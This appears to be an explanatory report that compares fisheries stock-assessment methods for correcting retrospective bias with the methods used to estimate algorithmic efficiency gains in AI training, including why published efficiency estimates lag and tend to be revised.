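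| Rho | Needless correction: long-term catch | Needless correction: stock | Missing correction: long-term catch | Missing correction: stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96% | 120% | 94% | 75% |
| 0.64 | 85% | 139% | 59% | 36% |
| 1.00 | 75% | 150% | 0% | 0% |

When rho is small, the two mistakes lose about the same amount of catch, but failing to correct leaves fewer fish in the sea. As rho grows, failing to correct loses much more catch than the other mistake. Real populations do not follow the formula this neatly, and the formula does not cover the years before the stock settles at its new level, when a fishing community takes most of its losses from a lower quota.

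Wiedenmann and Jensen estimated that cost for nine New England stocks by projecting what would have happened if the fleet had fished at the target rates from 2004. Total catch would have been 45% lower than the actual catch in the first year, a loss of $54 million, but 4% higher by 2007 and 120% higher by 2014. Over the whole period the fleet would have earned $126 million more, but only $40 million of that would have come from stocks other than Georges Bank haddock. The gain also depends on the projection's assumption that more spawning fish produce more young.

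A needless correction would bring the early losses without most of the later gains, and a larger rho would increase the loss. For Georges Bank cod in 2015, the adjustment was so large that scientists had serious doubts about setting catch targets from the adjusted abundance, though they relied on the assessment to conclude that the stock was still overfished. A depleted stock can remain below the overfished threshold even if the adjusted figure is quite inaccurate, but any error in that figure carries over into the catch limit.

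## Alternatives to the rho adjustment

The rho adjustment corrects the latest estimate but leaves the model as it was. Agencies can instead change the model until the pattern disappears, let some of its parameters vary over time, or drop the assessment and set catch by a simpler method. They can also keep the estimate and base the catch limit on the lower end of its confidence interval.

### Repairing a single model

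A retrospective pattern appears when something the model holds constant changes over time, so the obvious repair is to let it vary in the model. Assessors can split a survey series, treating the survey before and after a chosen year as two surveys, each with its own catchability (q). They can also raise natural mortality (M) or the catch figures from a chosen year onwards, trying different values until rho is close to zero.

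The true size of the invented stock from the section on causes is always 100 million fish, and q was 1 before the change. After a split, the model estimates a new q from the recent years alone, by dividing the survey index by the population it rebuilds from catches.

| What really changed | Survey index | Rebuilt population | New q | Latest estimate without the split | Latest estimate with the split |
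|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catchability doubled | 200 | 100 | 2 | 100 to 200 | 100 |
| Reported share of catch halved | 100 | 50 | 2 | 50 to 100 | 50 |
| M doubled, model keeps the old value | 100 | 67 | 1.5 | 67 to 100 | 67 |

The split removes the pattern in all three cases, but it gives the right stock size only if catchability really changed. In the other two, it moves the estimate further from the truth. The first two cases also produce the same new q, so the fitted model does not show which of them has happened. (As with the rho adjustment, an estimate of 50 would still lead to the intended real catch if the fleet went on reporting half of what it took.)

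Legault's working group found the same in its 2008 simulations. When the group split the surveys in the exact year of the change, the retrospective pattern disappeared from the most recent decade whether the cause was missing catch or a change in natural mortality, but the estimates were still biased. The assessments with split surveys also fitted the data well, so reviewers would have had no obvious reason to reject them.

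In another test, the group simulated separate faults in catch, M and q, and tried to repair each one by altering catch, M or q. It chose the alterations using the maps of influence on rho described in the section on causes. All nine repairs removed the pattern, but none brought the results closer to the truth. Even altering the faulty input did not help, probably because the maps did not show when the fault had begun.

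Assessors have used survey splitting on Georges Bank yellowtail flounder. It greatly reduced the retrospective pattern, but the estimates of q rose three- to fivefold, and nothing about the surveys could explain the increase. The group described the split as "aliasing an unknown mechanism", meaning that the new q stood in for some other, unidentified change.

Removing retrospective patterns by adjusting catch or natural mortality (M) has required equally large changes. Legault, Wiedenmann and colleagues (2023) report in *Data-rich but model-resistant* that the strong patterns in the north-east United States would disappear only if the missing catch were three to five times the reported catch, or if M had risen from 0.2 to nearly 1.0. Without fishing, 82% of fish would survive a year at an M of 0.2, but only 37% at an M of 1.0. Review panels have not found changes of that size believable.

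Kell and colleagues note that assessors can also remove a retrospective pattern by ignoring data. In the prediction test they prefer, assessors leave out the latest observations, use the model to predict them, and compare its errors with those of a naive forecast. The model's average absolute error divided by the naive forecast's is called the mean absolute scaled error, and a value below 1 means that the model did better. Unlike a small rho, a low score depends on observations that were not used to fit the model. But a model can predict a survey index well and still have the wrong stock size, because an error in catchability, q, can offset the error in stock size.

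### Averaging many repaired models

If several repairs work equally well and nobody knows which is right, one option is to use all of them. *Alternative Methodologies for Providing Interim Catch Advice for Eastern Georges Bank Cod* (Andrushchenko, Legault and Barrett, 2019) calls this the Rose approach, after Juliet's line that a rose by any other name would smell as sweet. The approach aims to give catch advice that holds up under a range of possible causes of the retrospective pattern, without identifying the actual cause.

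They demonstrated the method on the witch flounder assessment, which reviewers had rejected. They tried eight scenarios. Three multiplied the catch of all ages by a fixed amount starting in 2000, 2005 or 2010, and three did the same to M. The last two multiplied the catch of only young or only old fish starting in 2005. For each scenario, they tested multiples from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.5 and looked for one that brought rho for spawning stock biomass (SSB) to between −0.05 and 0.05. They found one for every scenario except the one with extra young fish in the catch, which a full application of the method would drop.

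Andrushchenko and colleagues then used each model to forecast the catch at F40%, the fishing rate at which an average young fish contributes 40% of the spawning biomass that it would contribute without fishing. In the scenarios with missing catch, they divided the forecast by the ratio of true catch to reported catch. If the true catch is three times the reported catch, a forecast of 900 tonnes includes 600 tonnes that nobody would report, so the limit should be 300 tonnes.

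The resulting catch advice for 2016 ranged from 222 to 572 tonnes, with a mean of 363. The original uncorrected model gave 708 tonnes, almost twice the mean. Every repair lowered the recommended catch, but the results differed by up to a factor of 2.6, and managers would have to choose a figure within that range.

Projections from the ensemble can carry the assumed fault forward, whereas the rho adjustment changes only the starting numbers. However, the ensemble takes much more work, and the choice of models can bias the advice. Andrushchenko and colleagues did not screen the eight scenarios for plausibility or other faults, and they note that a real application would need ground rules for doing so. The models also use the same survey and catch data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the ensemble omits the real cause, every model could be wrong in the same direction.

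*Rose vs. Rho* (Legault, 2020) compared the two methods on four stocks whose retrospective patterns differed in strength and direction. The ensemble can produce very different histories for the same stock. The rho adjustment is quick but leaves a break in the series, because it corrects only the last estimate. If a stock is estimated at 125 for three years in a row and the adjustment lowers the last estimate to 100, the stock seems to shrink in the third year. Legault prefers the ensemble where an agency has plenty of time and expertise to maintain it, and the rho adjustment elsewhere. The results differed enough that Legault advises managers who use the adjustment to consider changing their control rule or risk buffer.

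In *Simulation Testing Performance of Ensemble Models When Catch Data Are Underreported*, Brooks and Brodziak (2024) observe that assessors increasingly use ensembles, despite little guidance on how to build them and little evidence on whether they perform better than a single model.

### Letting parameters vary over time

A split or a step assumes that the change happened in one particular year. State-space models, such as the SAM model for Norwegian cod, can let the change be gradual. In a traditional model, the number of survivors follows exactly from F and M. A state-space model adds a random deviation each year:

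log(survivors) = log(fish at the start) − F − M + deviation

The model uses the data to estimate how large the deviations typically are. Assessors can treat M the same way, as a long-run median multiplied by a random factor each year, and can make a high value more likely after a year with a high value. They can also treat q and the selectivity of the fishing gear this way.

This flexibility does not make the possible causes easier to tell apart. Assessors still have to choose which of M, q or survival may vary, either by their own judgment or by using a statistical criterion.

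In *An investigation of factors affecting inferences from and reliability of state-space age-structured assessment models*, Miller, Britten and colleagues tested how well this works. They simulated 72 versions of a New England groundfish stock over 40 years. All of them had random variation in the number of young fish, and most also had it in survival, M, selectivity or q. In half of the versions, the fleet fished at 2.5 times F_MSY for the first 20 years and then at F_MSY, while in the rest it fished at F_MSY throughout. Survey errors were either small (a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log scale) or large (0.4), and the age data were correspondingly precise or noisy.

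For M, the larger of the two settings had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. If the median were 0.2, M would lie between about 0.12 and 0.33 in two years out of three. In some versions M varied independently from year to year, and in others its values were strongly correlated, so it could stay high for a long time.

Miller and colleagues simulated 100 histories for each version and fitted 20 models to each data set. The models differed in whether they had the right source of variation and in whether they estimated the median M or used its true value.

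Bias was generally lower and retrospective patterns were smaller when the observations were precise, fishing pressure had changed over time, and the model had the true median natural mortality rate (M). The Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, could usually identify which process was varying, but only when the data were precise and the variation was large. It could show whether the number of young fish depended on spawning biomass only if that biomass had varied widely and the number of young fish was otherwise fairly steady. Estimates of this relationship were often biased.

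Models with the wrong source of variation did not have large retrospective patterns. This helps managers who want stable advice, but it makes rho a poor warning sign, since a wrong model can have a small rho. The conditions for good performance are also hard to meet, because nobody knows the true median M of a real stock and a depleted stock tends to yield fewer samples.

The simulated faults varied randomly around a fixed median. None of the versions included a fleet that began to hide part of its catch, which is one of the main suspected causes of retrospective patterns in New England. The results are therefore better evidence of how state-space models handle natural fluctuation than of whether they would remove the strongest patterns there.

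### Abandoning the assessment: Georges Bank yellowtail flounder

Legault's group considered a strong retrospective pattern sufficient reason to reject an assessment. The north-east United States has no formal cut-off, but large positive rho values for SSB, especially when they persisted over several assessments, contributed to the rejection of models for Atlantic mackerel, Georges Bank cod, witch flounder and Georges Bank yellowtail flounder.

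*Collapse, recovery and collapse of an important fishery* (Hansell, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recounts the yellowtail's history. The fishery took about 21,000 tonnes a year at its peak around 1970, but the stock had collapsed by the mid-1990s. After the United States and Canada restricted fishing, assessments at the end of the decade showed the stock growing again. The two countries have assessed it jointly since 1998, at first with virtual population analysis.

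The retrospective pattern, with biomass revised down and fishing mortality up, appeared in 2000 and continued in later assessments. Splitting the surveys reduced it only temporarily. The model's problems became severe in the 2010s, and scientists from the two countries rejected the model in 2014.

They replaced it with a calculation from the surveys. They estimated biomass by scaling the catch per tow from the area the net swept to the area of the whole bank, then multiplied that biomass by a target harvest rate. Later they changed to a constant quota, which stays in force while survey biomass remains within set bounds. The survey-based approach lasted about a decade. In 2024 a review panel supported a return to a full assessment, now with the Woods Hole Assessment Model, the state-space software that Miller and colleagues used for their simulations.

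The new model covers 1973 to 2022 and includes random variation in survival, selectivity that changes over time, and a link between seabed temperature and the number of young fish. The diagnostics supported that link but not one between temperature and natural mortality. Hansell and colleagues report no major diagnostic problems, but only later assessments can test whether the model's estimates hold up.

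The stock is at an all-time low, but that is weak evidence against the survey-based quotas. Hansell and colleagues attribute the original depletion mainly to fishing and the failure to recover mainly to warmer water, which has coincided with low numbers of young fish since about 2010. Nobody can rerun those ten years with a rho-adjusted limit to see whether the stock would have done better.

### How simpler catch rules perform

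Agencies that reject an age-based model often assume that simpler methods avoid its problems, but Legault and colleagues note that nobody had formally tested this. They used simulations to compare 12 data-limited methods, the median of eight of those methods, and an age-structured model with the rho adjustment.

Their closed-loop simulation ran as follows:

1. A simulated groundfish stock lived through 50 years of fishing. During the last 20 of them, either M rose from 0.2 to 0.32 or 0.36, or the reported share of the catch fell to between 20% and 44%. The sizes of these changes were chosen to give a rho of about 0.5 for SSB.
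2. One of the 14 methods set a catch limit for two years from simulated survey and catch data.
3. The fleet caught that amount, or several times as much if part of its catch went unreported, and the stock responded.
4. The method set the next limit from the new data, and so on for 40 years.

The team varied the cause of the pattern, the earlier fishing pressure, the selectivity of the gear and whether managers cut the advised catch by 25%. They ran each method 1,000 times in each of the 16 resulting scenarios.

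No method was best in every case, and five consistently performed badly, with heavy overfishing and small stocks. Three of those five multiply survey biomass by a target rate, much like the first replacement for the yellowtail model. A fourth applies the historical median ratio of catch to survey index, and the fifth estimates the ratio at which the index stayed level. Cutting the catch by 25% reduced overfishing under these methods but did not end it. The ensemble of simpler methods also led to overfishing on average, though it was less severe.

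Seven methods, including the ensemble, led to overfishing in almost every year when part of the catch went unreported. The design suggests this happened because the limits applied only to reported catch. If the fleet reports a fifth of its catch, a limit of 1,000 tonnes means a real catch of 5,000. Methods that calculate the limit from survey biomass, or from ratios that include the years of full reporting, do not correct for this. Methods based on recent reported catches partly correct for it, because their limits start from the lower, reported amount.

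One of the better-performing alternatives sets the catch limit by adjusting the average catch of the last three years in line with the recent survey trend. With an average catch of 1,000 tonnes and an index falling by 10% a year, the next limit would be 900 tonnes. This method kept the stock healthy in most scenarios but was often overcautious, with spawning stock biomass (SSB) on average more than 50% above the level that gives the highest yield.

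The rho-adjusted model was among those that limited overfishing and kept SSB above that level on average. Its advice led to too much fishing only when catch was missing and the stock had started in good condition. When M had risen, its advice led to too little fishing, because it combined a downward correction with an M that was too low. The *Draft Index Based Methods Peer Review Report* on these simulations concluded that none of the simpler methods performed better overall than the rho-adjusted model.

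The test favored the adjusted model, however. Legault and colleagues gave it the correct form of selectivity and the true size of the errors in the data. Its catch advice always aimed at 75% of F40%, while the simpler methods had a 25% reduction in only half of the scenarios. The fault also continued for the whole 40 years, as the adjustment assumes. The results are good evidence against rejecting a model on the assumption that anything simpler is safer, but they do not show that the adjusted model would still outperform the simpler methods if the fault stopped or changed direction.

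The simpler rules in this study also leave managers without the measure they would use to judge a rebuilding plan, because the rules provide a catch limit but cannot establish whether the stock is overfished.

### Lower confidence bounds and simpler models

Froese and Pauly want agencies to remove any known bias from recent biomass estimates of depleted stocks, a proposal similar to the rho adjustment. They ask why agencies that knew of a strong bias, as in North Sea sole, had not corrected the estimate or at least widened its range. When a model's results are in strong doubt, they want managers to use the lower confidence limit instead of the mean or median.

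Using the lower limit of the interval is easy and leaves more fish in the sea than using the central estimate. But the interval may not account for bias at all. For Celtic Sea whiting in 2022, even the lower limit that ICES gave in 2023 was 39% above the 2025 estimate.

An interval from a single model also leaves out uncertainty about the choice of model. Kell and colleagues examined 1,440 versions of an assessment of Indian Ocean albacore tuna, which the regional tuna commission had built from different plausible assumptions. The estimates tended to fall in the zone for overfished stocks, but the uncertainty range of the reference version alone clustered towards the sustainable zone. Even a cautious value from that range could have been more optimistic than many of the other versions' estimates.

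Froese and Pauly would also return to simpler models. They object that standard assessments can have more than 40 parameters, that only a few experts can reproduce them, and that modellers fix some of the unknown values at whatever has worked before. Their main complaint concerns surplus production, the amount by which a stock would grow in a year without fishing. Standard models typically put its peak at 20% to 40% of maximum biomass. The classic two-parameter model puts it at half:

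surplus production = 4 × MSY × b × (1 − b)

Here b is biomass as a share of the unfished level, and MSY is the largest catch that the stock can sustain. At b = 0.1, production is 36% of MSY. Another standard curve, the Fox model, peaks at 37% of the unfished level and gives 63% of MSY at b = 0.1. If the first curve is right but managers use the Fox model, they will expect a badly depleted stock to grow when it can barely replace what the fleet takes.

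As evidence, Froese and Pauly cite a paper, with Froese as lead author, that compared two models with catch and biomass records for nearly 100 stocks. The two-parameter model matched most of the points, but a widely used complex model did not, especially for depleted stocks. Nobody observes biomass directly, so the records also depend on estimates and the comparison is not fully independent.

Simpler models can have the same fault as complex ones. Legault's group reports that all types of model had similar problems once the data included a simulated disturbance. For Georges Bank yellowtail, switching to some of the simpler models would even have raised the catch limit. Simple models may be more useful as backups. DTU Aqua's *Robust management procedures and advice for data limited stocks* (2024), from Denmark's national fisheries institute, describes a tool that fits a surplus production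 model to stocks with an age-based assessment, so that a replacement is ready if the main model fails. The same project introduced catch rules that lower the limit according to the measured uncertainty, and ICES has added them to its guidelines.

### What each response costs

None of these methods requires managers to know the cause of the pattern, but each works well only if the stock or the data meet certain conditions.

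| Response | What it assumes | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair one model | The repair matches the real cause and its timing | Little extra work, but changes that may be hard to believe | The pattern vanishes and the estimate is still wrong |
| Average many repaired models | The real cause is among those tried | Much time and expertise, and a wide range of advice | The choice of models biases the result |
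| Let parameters vary | The right process is free to vary | Precise data and good knowledge of M | A wrong model shows only a small rho |
| Set catch by a simpler rule | The survey tracks the stock and the fleet reports its catch consistently | No verdict on stock status, and often some lost catch | Overfishing continues for years if catch is missing |
| Use the lower confidence bound | The bias is smaller than the interval | Lost catch when the central estimate is right | The whole interval lies above the true stock |
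| Use a simpler population model | A few parameters describe how the stock grows | Information on age goes unused | Missing catch or a change in q misleads it too |

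## How algorithmic efficiency is estimated and why the estimates lag

The most direct way to measure a gain in algorithmic efficiency is to train one model with old methods and another with new ones until they perform equally well, then divide the first model's compute by the second's. If the old methods take three times as much compute, the efficiency gain is threefold. But nobody uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model with the methods of 2015, so researchers have to infer the gain from models that developers trained for other reasons, or from much smaller experiments.

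### Fitting a trend to published results

The halving time of about 8 months used earlier comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, measuring how well each model predicts the next word. The calculation also requires each model's publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and amount of training text. Only 231 models had all of these.

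The starting point is a scaling law, a formula that relates prediction error to the size of the model and its training data:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues added time to the formula by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with a model's publication date. A 2020 model therefore counts as larger than a 2015 model with the same number of parameters. The growth rates that best fit the data are the estimates of algorithmic progress.

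Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, so the rates at which the two requirements fall can be added. For example, if the parameters needed for a given error halved every 24 months and the text needed halved every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their formula. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, and the ten best together gave 7.8 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

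This trend would imply a total gain of about 22,000-fold if extended over 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues caution that they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Versions of the formula in which the benefit of new methods depended on scale fitted almost as well as the preferred one. The method works only over several years, so a regulator cannot use it to estimate last year's rate.

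### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Next-word prediction is a narrow measure, and most tests of broader ability are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and fitted them all at once:

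score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that share tests with each of them. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, is at 2.65.

The next step brings in training compute, F:

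C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, the models share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Using that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the models that were most capable at release. Better methods therefore added as much capability each year as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability halves in under five months.

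The result depends heavily on k, because if extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the observed progress. The first two Llama generations gave gains of 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 gave about 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their overall range is 1 to 50. When they estimated k from all models with known compute, the gain was only 2.7 times a year. This is probably too low, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the calculation credits some of the methods' effect to compute.

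### Retraining old and new designs

Experiments can separate the two effects directly. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of the Transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that most current language models use. In a model with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

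Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, which shapes the signal passing through each unit, saved about 15% of the compute, and the choice of learning-rate schedule hardly mattered. Multiplying the separate gains also exaggerated the total. For four improvements, the product was a factor of about 3.4, but when the team reversed all four at once, the difference was a factor of only about 1.3. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would work worse than in the Model T.

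The team then compared designs at different scales. Before the Transformer, many language models used a design called long short-term memory (LSTM), which processes text one word at a time. As compute increased, prediction error fell faster for Transformers than for LSTMs. Ten times more compute reduced the error above an assumed floor by about 14% for the LSTM and 19% for an early Transformer. An LSTM needs much more compute to make up for this difference. On these figures, the Transformer's advantage slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

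Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, reports that in the first version of the experiments, the Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. A Transformer trained with 10^17 FLOP would match an LSTM trained with nearly 3 × 10^18.

The other innovation whose value grows with scale is a better division of compute between parameters and text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute for larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase parameters and text more evenly, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction makes little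 difference at 10^20 FLOP, but reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and more than 30 at 10^25.

A 2026 revision of their paper gives this breakdown of the gain from 2012 to 2023, at the compute used for leading models in 2023. The parts multiply to give the total, so the shares are on a log scale.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
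| Better division between parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the total. In the first version, they accounted for 91% of the gain extrapolated to the 2025 compute frontier.

At 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations that the team tested together improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9. Adding estimates from other studies for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, raises this to about 76, still far below the 22,000 from the fitted trend. At 2023 compute, the total is 3,360, which is 6.5 times smaller than the trend's figure. The difference may come from better data or from innovations that the team did not include.

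The large-scale figures are extrapolations, because the biggest experimental models had 29 million parameters and the leading models of 2023 used more than 10,000 times as much compute. The team varied the measured difference in slope between the two designs by 25% in either direction, while holding the error at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, which would make the Transformer's advantage smaller.

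### Why there is no single rate

If the gain depends on scale, so does its growth rate. Forethought calculates from the first version of the experiments that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 13 months for models held at 10^18 FLOP, and about every 7 months for leading models, whose compute kept growing. Part of what looked like a steady supply of new ideas therefore came from using a few old ideas at a larger scale.

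The rate also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year without changing the method. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency gain grows by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero. A regulator could read the 63% figure as rapid progress even though the developer's method has not changed.

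The assumption of a constant 2 may also be wrong. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts designs grew with compute, one estimating a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. Other innovations may lose value at scale. One paper found that filtering the training data helps when compute is limited, but that not filtering is better with enough compute.

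### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scale matters differently depending on whether a developer is matching an old capability or creating a new one. Suppose a leading model took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023, and another developer matches it in 2025 with 10^24. The second developer has made a tenfold gain in catch-up efficiency, which is the compute saved in reproducing an older capability. Researchers can compare the two models because both exist.

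Suppose the leading developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model in 2025, and no earlier model can match it. To measure progress at the frontier, researchers would need to know how capable a 10^26 FLOP model would have been with 2023 methods. Nobody trained that model, so they would have to extrapolate.

Frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year on the capability scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year, which leaves somewhat less than half of the rise to larger training runs.

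The estimated efficiency gain for models with the best methods at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, was a factor of about 9 a year, compared with 6 for the most capable models. The ranges overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence that the two rates differ.

Catching up can be easier because the leaders have already done some of the work. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the compute for the new model's final training run does not include the compute used to train the stronger model. This saves compute for the developer who catches up, but the first developer to reach that capability could not have saved compute this way. Whether a rule can stop models below a threshold from reaching an older capability depends mainly on catch-up efficiency.

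### What delays or hides the data

Researchers can estimate efficiency only for models whose compute they know, at least approximately. Developers often don't publish it, and the 2024 study left out about 40% of the models it had collected, mostly because necessary information was missing. The capability scale adds another delay because it includes a model only once at least four benchmark scores are available.

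Even a published compute figure may leave out some of the compute that went into a model. Developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation or how much text they generated with other models. Ho and colleagues raise the possibility that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Omitting this compute makes a model's methods look more efficient than they were, so missing information can make progress look faster as well as slower.

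Post-training is the work done on a model after its main training run, such as rewarding it for correct solutions. The 2024 study excluded it, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cover only innovations up to 2023. Since then, developers have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises one analysis in which reasoning models were as large an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. It also reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. An estimate based only on the main training run would miss much of this progress.

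Reasoning models also show how quickly an estimate can become outdated. When Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend as of September 2024, the projection was slightly too low for the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier that year was a reasoning model.

A model's score at release can understate what its training made possible, because the same model may later score higher with a better prompt, software that lets it use tools, or more compute while answering. Researchers may then find that the older model already had a capability they first recorded in a newer one.

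Scale-dependent innovations delay the estimates even when developers publish everything. An innovation that yields a modest gain in a small experiment may turn out to yield a large one only after someone pays for a large training run. Researchers can also be wrong about a method for years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the 2020 advice on model size as a mistake corrected only in 2022.

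Undisclosed methods may have an effect similar to unreported catch, which causes a retrospective pattern only if the reported share changes. If developers always kept the same share of their efficiency secret, estimates from public methods would understate its level but not its growth rate. If that share increased, the estimates would understate both.

For example, suppose public methods become three times as efficient each year, or nine times over two years. Over the same two years, the best secret methods go from matching the public ones to being four times as efficient. The true gain is then 36-fold over two years, or sixfold a year, which is twice the public rate. If the secret methods later became public, researchers would revise their estimates upwards.

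This remains a hypothesis, because none of the three methods measures how much efficiency developers keep secret. The comparison is also imperfect, because unreported fish are missing from the catch data, while a model built with secret methods still has public benchmark scores. If the model's compute is known, researchers can use the capability scale to detect the gain without knowing how the developer achieved it. Secrecy about methods matters more for experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues, which can only test innovations the team knows about.

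### An estimate that overlooked models can only lower

Researchers often measure catch-up efficiency by recording the least compute known to reach a given score by a given date. This method needs no scaling law, but adding an overlooked model can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

Suppose that in early 2025, the least compute known to have been enough for a certain score by the end of 2024 was 10^24 FLOP. In 2026, someone tests another model from 2024, which used 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and it reaches the score too. The estimate for 2024 falls to 4 × 10^23. If that model had used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate would have stayed at 10^24, because an overlooked model can lower the minimum but not raise it.

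Algorithmic efficiency estimates are revised in one direction even if every score and compute figure is correct and nobody favours one result over another. Biomass estimates are different because an additional survey can move them in either direction.

Ho and colleagues checked their main results with a version of this method. They divided the capability scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they selected the first model with a known compute figure and each later model that had used less compute than any before it. A line through these points gives the yearly reduction in compute. Across ten bands, the reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They consider the method unreliable because each band contains so few models.

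Corrections to existing data can raise the minimum. If the newly tested model had really used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate would return to 10^24 FLOP. The same would happen if the model's training data had included the test questions and researchers withdrew its score.

Such corrections are especially likely for the model that sets the minimum. Suppose ten models all used 10^24 FLOP, but outside estimates of their compute are often wrong by a factor of two. The lowest of the ten estimates will probably be well below 10^24 because it has the largest downward error. When developers later publish the true figures, the minimum will rise. Revisions to this kind of estimate therefore always go in the same direction only if the existing scores and compute figures don't change.

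A lower minimum means higher efficiency, but not necessarily faster growth, because the growth rate depends on the minimums for at least two dates, and researchers can find overlooked models from any of them. In the next table, before any new tests, the least compute known to reach a given score is 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022 and 10^24 FLOP in 2024.

| Overlooked models found | Minimum for 2022 | Minimum for 2024 | Halving time |
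|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 12 months |
| One from 2024 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| One from 2022 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 35 months |
| One from each year | 1.6 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 | 12 months |

Researchers would repeatedly revise their estimate of efficiency growth upwards only if the later minimum kept falling by a larger factor than the earlier one. That could happen if recent models were always the least thoroughly tested, just as the youngest fish have appeared in the fewest surveys. But finding an overlooked model from the start of the period would lower the estimate.

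## Whether efficiency estimates have been revised in one direction

Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows have mostly risen since the first one appeared in 2020. In that study, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI rebuilt popular open-source image classifiers and found that by 2019 a model needed 44 times less training compute to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites the result as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. In 2022 Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to computer vision results and found that the compute requirement halved every 9 months. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that it halved every 8 months for language models.

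Most of the 2025 estimates were higher. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and others, gave a gain of about 3 times a year, and the benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues gave about 6. The highest figure, 16 to 60 times a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

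The 2026 estimates are more scattered. In February, Anson Ho, the first author of both studies by Ho and colleagues, gave a best guess of 10× a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found only 1.6× a year for models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

| Published | Estimate by | What it measures | Years covered | Efficiency gain a year |
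|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet at image classification | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| 2022 | Erdil and Besiroglu | Computer vision | Up to 2022 | 2.5× |
| 2024 | Ho and colleagues | Next-word prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.8× (1.8–5.3×) |
| 2025 | *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | Up to 2025 | 3× |
| 2025 | Gundlach and colleagues, first version | Listed innovations, at the scale of leading models | 2012–2023 | 2.2× |
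| 2025 | Ho and colleagues | Many benchmarks, most capable models | Up to 2025 | 6× (1–50×) |
| 2025 | MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 2023–2025 | 16–60× |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | Recent years | 10× (2–50×) |
| 2026 | Gundlach and colleagues, revised | Listed innovations, at the scale of leading models | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| 2026 | Gundlach | Small models with fixed data | 2019–2026 | 1.6× |

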